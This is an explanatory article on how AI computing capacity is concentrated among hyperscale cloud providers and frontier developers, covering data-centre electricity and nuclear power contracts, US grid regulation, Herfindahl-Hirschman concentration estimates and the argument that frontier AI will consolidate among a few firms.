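# Concentration of AI infrastructure among hyperscale cloud providers and the allocation of nuclear and other power to data centres

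## Hyperscalers, data centres and the electricity they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) services run in data centres, buildings that house servers, storage and networking equipment and the machinery that powers and cools them. Developers of the most capable AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a few very large companies own most of them. These companies now want so much electricity that they have begun to sign 15- to 25-year contracts for the output of nuclear power plants. Chips, grid connections and dependable power are in short supply, so whoever holds them has some influence over who can build and sell advanced AI.

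In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises governments, published *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It put the largest technology companies' capital expenditure above $400 billion for 2025 and expected a further 75% increase in 2026. Five of these companies together now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

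### From a chatbot to a power plant

OpenAI built the model behind ChatGPT by training it, which means adjusting billions of numerical values until the model predicts text well. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Training and inference both need computing capacity, or compute. OpenAI owns very little of the compute it uses and rents most of it from Microsoft, Oracle and the younger company CoreWeave.

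The question therefore goes to a data centre run by one of these cloud providers, where the chips are probably Nvidia's. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble them into servers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a study by Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

Electricity reaches a data centre through high-voltage lines and a substation. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the supplier is usually the utility Dominion Energy. A nuclear plant that feeds the grid might belong to Constellation Energy, the largest owner of reactors in the United States, but gas is the more common fuel. The IEA projects that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, as reported in Kitson (2026),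 *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. A shared grid mixes the output of all its plants, so nobody can trace the power in a given server back to a given reactor.

Money moves along the same chain. Users pay OpenAI a monthly subscription, and software companies pay it by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI pays its cloud providers for computing capacity, and they pay for the buildings, chips and electricity. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the list price for this capacity is a rate per chip per hour, but large customers negotiate contracts that commit them to a minimum spend.

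The IEA estimates that a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time. Answering all the world's conventional internet searches with such queries would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres consume. Video generation and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more per request. Although efficiency per task has been improving at least tenfold a year, total consumption has kept rising.

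### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and frontier developers

Three terms describe the companies in this chain, and they overlap.

A *hyperscaler* is one of the largest owners of data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, lists five American hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Carpinelli and colleagues use the word only for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They call Meta a "quasi-hyperscaler" because it builds mainly for its own applications, and put Oracle among the smaller providers. A statistic about "the hyperscalers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which companies it covers. The five-company list applies here unless a source counts differently.

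A *neocloud* is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best-known example. The older cloud companies also host websites, databases and corporate software, and these services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue.

A *frontier developer* is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable AI models, whether or not it owns any chips.

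Google fits two of these descriptions, since it owns data centres on the largest scale and its Google DeepMind division builds the Gemini models. It also rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. CoreWeave fits only one because it rents out chips but builds no frontier models. The table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which describes the situation in early 2026.

| Company | What it is | Where its compute comes from |
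|---|---|---|
| Google | Hyperscaler and frontier developer | Mostly its own chips, many of its own design |
| Meta | Hyperscaler and frontier developer | Its own, plus rentals from Google and CoreWeave |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler with a smaller in-house AI lab | Its own, plus rentals from neoclouds |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler with a smaller in-house AI lab | Mostly its own |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | Its own, mainly for renting out |
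| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Its own, for renting out |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |

Even hyperscalers rent compute from one another and from neoclouds, so the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. Among the large stand-alone developers, only xAI owned most of the compute it used, and SpaceX has since acquired xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning more compute.

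### Power, energy and the draw of a chip

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time. A data centre that draws 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). At that rate, it uses 876,000 MWh over the 8,760 hours of a year, or a little under 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Grid connections and power plants are rated in megawatts, while electricity bills and national statistics mostly use megawatt-hours and their multiples.

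Journalists often translate these units into homes. According to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), a 100 MW data centre can use as much power as 100,000 households, an average of one kilowatt each. American households use more, about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year on the IEA's figures, so the same data centre would use as much as roughly 73,000 of them.

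Chips carry a power rating of their own, the thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip will draw under sustained load. For Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, the bank MUFG (2026) gives 700 watts. The building needs a good deal more than that for each chip. Epoch AI estimates the facility's peak demand with a short formula:

*facility power = chip rating × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE*

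The factor 1.82 covers the other parts of the computing system, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's power to the power of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses consumed no power. With an illustrative PUE of 1.1, each H100 accounts for 700 × 1.82 × 1.1, or about 1,400 watts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 MW, although the chips themselves are rated at 70 MW in total.

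The multiplier varies with the equipment, and Epoch AI uses 2.5 for a data centre built around Nvidia's later GB200 systems. A company that announces "a gigawatt" of AI capacity could mean a gigawatt for the chips, which would need 2 GW or more at the grid connection, or a gigawatt for the whole site, which would leave half or less for the chips. Actual consumption is lower than either peak because the chips do not all run at full load all the time.

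### Why data centres want supply at all hours

Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, and they lose value as newer ones arrive. The owner earns nothing from them during a power cut. Many customers also expect cloud services to work at any time. Data centres therefore keep batteries that take over instantly and generators for longer outages. Operators rarely use this equipment, as the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains, but could not meet their reliability standards without it.

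Data centre operators are interested in firm power, which is electricity they can count on at all hours. A solar farm cannot provide it alone, but a nuclear reactor comes close because it runs day and night for well over a year between refuelling stops.

Data centres need power at every hour, but their demand is not steady. Thousands of chips in an AI cluster start and pause together, and the IEA reports repeated swings in demand of more than half of rated capacity within a second. No reactor can change its output that quickly, so operators add batteries to smooth the swings. Leaving the grid altogether is expensive because a site that relies on its own gas generators must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, or 130 to 170 MW for a 100 MW data centre. Most operators prefer a grid connection, which gives them the rest of the system as backup.

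### Who runs the American grid

Most of the institutions involved are American. US companies own most of the world's AI compute, and technology companies have signed nearly all their nuclear contracts in the United States. The country also has roughly half of all data-centre capacity, according to estimates cited by Carpinelli and colleagues.

A *utility* delivers electricity to homes and businesses in a defined territory, usually as a monopoly. It owns the local wires, and data centres normally apply to it for a connection. A state commission approves the rates it charges. In some states, such as Georgia, the main utility also owns most of the power plants that serve its customers. Pennsylvania and Ohio opened generation to competition, and independent companies own the plants there.

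A *grid operator* balances electricity supply and demand across a region from moment to moment. It decides which plants run, operates the wholesale market where they sell power, and plans new transmission lines, but it doesn't own the plants or the lines. PJM, the largest in the country, covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, and its territory includes the Virginia cluster. Much of the Southeast has no independent grid operator, so utilities there balance supply and demand themselves.

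The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and must approve any change to PJM's market rules. States regulate retail rates. A large data centre involves both federal and state regulation because it usually buys power at retail from a utility, while its demand affects wholesale prices and may require new interstate transmission.

A *capacity market* is an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year, in addition to what they earn from selling energy. It is meant to keep enough plants in service for the hours of highest demand. PJM quotes the price in dollars per megawatt per day. At an illustrative price of $300, a plant with 1,000 MW of accepted capacity would collect $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. When forecasts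 of data-centre demand rise faster than the supply of plants, the auction price tends to rise for everyone in the region. Texas, which attracts many data centres, has no capacity market, and FERC has no authority over prices on most of the state's grid.

### How much electricity data centres use

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption at data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's total consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

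The IEA published its latest projection in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter of the World Energy Outlook, on 19 November 2026. Data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under that scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The increase of 515 TWh equals about 59 GW of continuous additional demand, or the full output of about 59 large reactors. Demand would have to grow by just under 16% a year to reach that level, slightly slower than in 2025.

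The number depends on the scenario's assumptions. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that the scenario includes government policies that are firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that every pledge will be met. The agency's central figure for 2030 has changed little, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026 and about 1,000 TWh now. The IEA's projections for 2035 are much less certain. In 2025 they ranged from about 700 TWh, if AI adoption disappoints and bottlenecks persist, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption speeds up and supply chains hold up.

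Developers' plans are another reason to be cautious about any single figure. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At full capacity all year, they would use about 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Some planned data centres will never open, and those that do will fill with servers gradually.

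Data centre electricity use is also uneven across the world. Data centres in the United States used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in 2024, while those in Africa used less than one. Within a country, data centres cluster in a few places, so a modest increase in national demand can overwhelm a local grid. A company can have a data centre running in two or three years, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Until enough of them are built, there will be too little computing capacity and electricity to meet demand, which raises the questions of who holds the existing infrastructure and who should get the limited supply.

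## How concentrated AI computing capacity is

The company that owns an AI chip, the company that controls it under a contract and the company that uses it may all be different. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. The neocloud owns the chips, Microsoft decides who gets them while its contract lasts, and the customer runs models on them.

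A company can gain the use of AI chips without any change in who owns them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic gained the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what it had been using at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, still owns the chips, so the deal doesn't change a list of owners.

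Contracts also give AI developers different degrees of control over the chips they use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for the computing capacity behind these services, but it may not be able to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding such capacity could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. Most contract terms are private, so the best public estimates cover who owns and uses the chips rather than who controls them.

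### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on low-precision numbers, which are good enough for much AI work. Google's own chip, the TPU, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100 in its seventh generation, so a million seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100e.

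Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around 5 million H100 equivalents, or about a quarter of the total. Its TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, but this excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Neoclouds probably own the largest share of the rest. Other owners include companies that buy chips for their own use, research laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, which have support from governments outside the United States but mostly belong to companies.

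Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from several kinds of evidence. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. One of these, from the research firm Omdia, puts Microsoft's 2024 purchases of Nvidia's Hopper chips at 485,000, compared with 224,000 for Meta and 169,000 for Google.

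Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves. Finally, it runs a simulation that draws each uncertain input many times from a plausible range, and reports the median result with a 90% interval.

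Epoch AI had the least evidence for Oracle, with only one analyst's estimate, covering 2024. Compute is also hard to estimate for Google and Amazon because both buy Nvidia chips while investing in their own, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Epoch AI's earlier version of the ownership estimate put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The two versions differ by several percentage points, so the increase of eight points is only approximate, but both show ownership becoming more concentrated.

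Epoch AI's latest figure for the five companies' combined share is for the end of 2025, and the market has grown a great deal since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, most of the compute in place at the end of 2026 will have been added during the year. Google's share may have risen. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. But Broadcom had also planned to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic, and Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. The five companies' share could therefore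 have risen or fallen.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the compute that five frontier developers use for research, training and inference, including on rented chips. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, are meant to exclude chips that serve other parts of their parent companies. The last column below shows each developer's share of the five-company total.

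| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

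OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling as the capacity grew, which gives roughly 900 H100e per megawatt. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

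The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. That would be almost three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper, since many were Google's and Amazon's own designs.

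The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest serves DeepMind and other internal uses, such as selecting the content and advertisements people see. DeepMind may therefore have had less compute than OpenAI, although Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

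The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the operating total in the first case and 51% in the second. In May 2026, before it published the detailed table, Epoch AI concluded that their share was probably under half. Uses of the other chips included recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and scientific software.

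The ranking has probably changed since December 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its reported cloud bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing more slowly, at about threefold a year.

### One number for concentration

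Economists often summarise the market shares in an industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Each *s* is one firm's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a firm with 25% of the market adds 625 points, while 25 firms with 1% each add only 25 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800 (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

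Epoch AI's ownership estimates correspond to shares of roughly 25% for Google and 17.5%, 12.5%, 11% and 5% for the other four hyperscalers. The squares of these shares add up to about 1,233, and the remaining 29% adds another 29 points if it belongs to owners with about 1% each. The HHI for ownership is therefore about 1,250, equivalent to eight equal firms and well below the agencies' threshold. The exact split among the other four hyperscalers makes little difference, since equal shares would give an HHI of about 1,180.

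The same calculation for the five developers in the table gives a much higher HHI of about 2,200, based on shares of 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. Any market defined as only five firms would exceed the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, because even five firms of equal size would score 2,000. The differences in size between these developers add only about 200 points. Uncertainty in the estimates does not change this much. With Google DeepMind at the top of its interval and the others at their medians, the HHI would be about 2,450.

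Concentration is much lower if the market is all AI compute in operation (16 million H100e). The five developers' shares then range from about 4% to 11%, and the squares of those shares add up to only 325. Other users would add to this total, but most of them are probably small.

The right market boundary depends on how easily a customer could switch to something else. A chip that selects advertisements belongs in the same market as one that trains a frontier model if its owner would readily move it from one job to the other. Meta probably moved chips towards frontier AI in late 2025. A few hundred chips in a university laboratory are a poor substitute for a large cluster for training a new model, but they could still run a model for some users, so the market for inference is probably wider than the market for training.

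### Concentration further up the supply chain

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each step in the production of AI, from the finished model back to the raw materials. The results are for July 2026, and a selection appears below.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19%, top provider | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, top three providers | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74%, top three firms | 2,030 |
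| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, top firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Some chips require the metal gallium.

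Akimitsu argues from these numbers that the public debate about competition in AI focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. Models need compute, compute needs chips, and chips need packaging and lithography. A supplier that nobody can replace has leverage over everyone who depends on its product, however many competitors there are further down the chain. American antitrust agencies can do little about this because the suppliers are foreign companies or, for some minerals, controlled by foreign governments. Export controls and industrial policy are more likely tools.

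The danger may be losing access to an input rather than paying more for it. Under standard assumptions, a small increase in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. A 10% price increase makes the product 5% more expensive if the input makes up half the cost, but only 0.01% more expensive if it makes up a thousandth. Gallium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could easily afford to pay more for it, but they cannot do without it. China demonstrated this kind of leverage when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

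Akimitsu's figures are least reliable for the two least concentrated layers, models and cloud. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of its activity. That share is unlikely to be typical, since OpenAI has around a billion users, most of whom probably use ChatGPT directly. Akimitsu warns that OpenRouter is a single platform and does not cover the whole market. For the cloud, Akimitsu uses revenue instead of installed computing capacity, and that revenue includes databases and other services that have little to do with AI.

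Newer cloud figures are similar. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) takes these numbers from Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry. The squared shares of the top five add up to 1,325, down from 1,435 a year earlier, so the cloud market became a little less concentrated while it grew by 55%.

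That change can be consistent with the rising concentration of chip ownership, because the companies that earn cloud revenue and those that own chips only partly overlap. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but is not in the cloud ranking. Anthropic is in the ranking with 2% of the revenue, although it has rented nearly all its chips from other companies.

The contrast between the top and bottom of the chain is also partly due to how Akimitsu defined the markets. The steps in chipmaking are narrow markets, each for a product with few or no substitutes. A market for one type of machine that only one company makes will always score 10,000. "Cloud infrastructure" is a much broader market, and a narrower definition might well produce a higher score.

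Nvidia's measured share can depend heavily on how the market is defined. Akimitsu lists a single firm with about 86% of AI accelerators, which would mean an HHI of at least 7,396. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had supplied only about two-thirds of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, which would contribute roughly 4,200 points. Different methods may explain some of the gap, but the treatment of Google's TPUs is probably important too. Google had kept most of them for its own data centres, so they add to the world's compute but add little to the market in which other companies buy chips.

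Akimitsu's main finding very likely holds despite these objections. Six equal suppliers of large AI clusters would score about 1,670, and even three would score only 3,333. Nothing suggests that the market for rented compute is nearly as concentrated as advanced packaging, which scores 8,100.

AI computing capacity is more concentrated by country than by company. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 5,284, more than four times the figure for ownership by company. Akimitsu finds the same pattern among frontier models. The HHI by developers' home country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, although the market remained fragmented among companies.

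### Markets for very large clusters

A developer that wants to train a frontier model needs a great many chips with fast connections between them, and few companies can supply these. The global cloud HHI of around 1,400 measures concentration across the whole cloud market, including services that would not meet this need, so it is a poor guide to the developer's choices.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI survey of just over 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026. They had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents (H100e), equal to roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Calculating a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration for this market would require a list of the sites that outside customers can rent, because many are reserved for their owners or for a single customer.

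A narrower market definition can raise the HHI, as older data show. In 2022, Synergy Research Group's *Q3 Cloud Spending Up Over $11 Billion from 2021 Despite Major Headwinds* covered a market that included private clouds, which providers run for individual customers. The three largest providers had a larger share, 72%, of the public cloud alone. Even if they had divided that share equally, the HHI would have been at least 1,728. Amazon was well ahead of Google, so the true figure was probably above 1,800.

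However, narrower markets are not always more concentrated. Akimitsu cites a 2021 study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Neoclouds are tiny in the overall cloud market but much more important in AI computing, and SpaceX now rents out large clusters too. A developer looking for 100,000 chips might have more potential suppliers than it did a few years ago, though those suppliers may not have chips available.

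### Concentration and market power

Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or impose worse terms, without losing so many customers that it no longer pays. A high HHI is a reason to look for market power but does not prove it exists. Akimitsu summarises a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro (2019) that concentration can also increase because efficient companies win customers from less efficient ones. For example, Google's large share of compute would produce the same HHI whether it came from the advantages of designing its own chips or, more worryingly, from customers staying only because moving their data and software elsewhere cost too much.

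A low HHI doesn't prove that competition is healthy either, especially when supply is short. Suppose customers need 100 units of compute and ten companies can each provide 10.5. The HHI is only 1,000, but without any one of the companies, the other nine can supply only 94.5 units, so some customers must accept whatever terms that company offers. Electricity market regulators call such a company a pivotal supplier, and all ten are pivotal in this example.

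The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though the cloud market was not becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. Even a small supplier can charge more when chips are this scarce.

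## The argument that frontier AI will consolidate among three to five providers

The cost structure of frontier AI is a more lasting reason to expect few providers than the chip shortage, which may ease as manufacturers expand. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while answering one more question with it costs very little. Industries with costs like these often end up with a handful of large companies.

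### Who makes the forecast

The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, writing that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration". They had first circulated the paper in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra had softened their wording. The revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), says that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future".

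Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he expected "three, maybe four" companies in AI, as in cloud computing. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others, while high entry costs tend to leave a small group of companies. In his view, a newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match the incumbents' expertise, and its arrival would reduce the profits it hoped to share. Amodei has an interest in this forecast, since Anthropic's investors need to believe that competition will leave the company some profit.

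Competition authorities have warned about concentration without predicting how many companies will remain. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority named three risks, which Korinek and Vipra summarise. Companies that control essential inputs could restrict access to them, companies already strong in consumer or business markets could distort competition in AI models, and partnerships could extend the power of the largest companies. American, British and European Union authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement that July.

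Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that industry trends pointed to consolidation by the top developers, "especially Anthropic and OpenAI". If those two pulled away from the rest, the market would have two leaders and be more concentrated than Amodei expects.

### Few owners or few developers

Forecasts of consolidation often conflate a claim about who will own the infrastructure with a claim about who will develop frontier models, but either could be true without the other.

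The number of frontier AI developers can differ widely from the number of companies that own data centres. If four companies owned every large data centre but rented space to anyone at the same price, dozens of developers could still compete at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both got there on rented chips. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition between model developers even though Nvidia, one step up the supply chain, controlled an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Conversely, frontier AI would be a duopoly if two developers rented nearly all the data centres, even if 50 companies owned them.

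Hyperscalers' capital spending is therefore good evidence about who will own computing capacity, but only indirect evidence about how many developers will build frontier models. It limits the number of developers if the owners keep the capacity for their own models or charge more rent than most developers can pay.

The argument for few developers has four premises:

1. The fixed cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.
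2. Only a few companies can finance it.
3. Revenue buys compute, which produces better models and more revenue, so the leaders pull away.
4. Renting, efficiency gains and open-weight models do not let others keep up.

### Premise 1: the rising fixed cost

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast quantity of general data, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning for a particular use is a smaller fixed cost, and running the model is a variable cost that grows with each request. The average cost of a unit of output is then:

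*average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity sold + variable cost per unit*

AI developers benefit from economies of scale. If a developer spends $10 billion on a model and $1 to generate each million tokens, and sells 10 quadrillion tokens, its average cost is $2 per million. A rival with the same costs and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11 per million. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, find errors in computer code and plan holidays, which spreads the fixed cost over many markets.

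Fixed costs have grown very quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) compiles estimates that training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60–100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. The expense also recurs. Patel suggested to Amodei that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margins once it no longer had the best model.

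Grogan himself thinks these costs were never technically necessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, for a reported training cost of under $6 million. R1 used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek's engineers reduced the cost further by calculating at low precision. Any laboratory can copy these methods from the company's technical reports. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model by putting more effort into the later stages of training.

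But Korinek and Vipra point out that cost estimates like DeepSeek's usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. R1 also matched an existing model, which is generally easier than producing the first of its kind. The later stages of training need compute too, as do models that reason at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Part of that money pays for serving customers, so it isn't all a fixed cost. But even if the cost of a single pre-training run has stopped rising, the total cost of staying at the frontier is very probably still rising.

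### Premise 2: who can pay

S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. At that cost, a newcomer would have to spend $125–180 billion to build as much capacity, and would need to secure the power to run it.

Few companies invest on that scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the guidance that four hyperscalers have given investors on their 2026 capital spending.

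| Company | Guidance in January 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October figures add up to $720–740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending goes on AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. Including a fifth company could bring the 2026 total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

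The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion, 35–39% more than in 2026. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, on top of $152 billion in leases that have yet to start and other obligations, so it could not easily cut back if demand weakened.

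However, a developer does not need to own a data centre, and investors have funded newcomers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a popular leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone prepared to spend enough could reach the frontier. Meta is a more recent entrant, and described Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model" in its results for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026).

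Both cases are weaker counterexamples than they look. Musk had exceptional access to capital, and three years later xAI was part of SpaceX and renting one of its main data centres to Anthropic. Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute and could pay for Muse with advertising revenue, but its operating income still fell 37% from a year earlier while its costs rose 68%. Renting compute lowers the initial outlay but not the total cost. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

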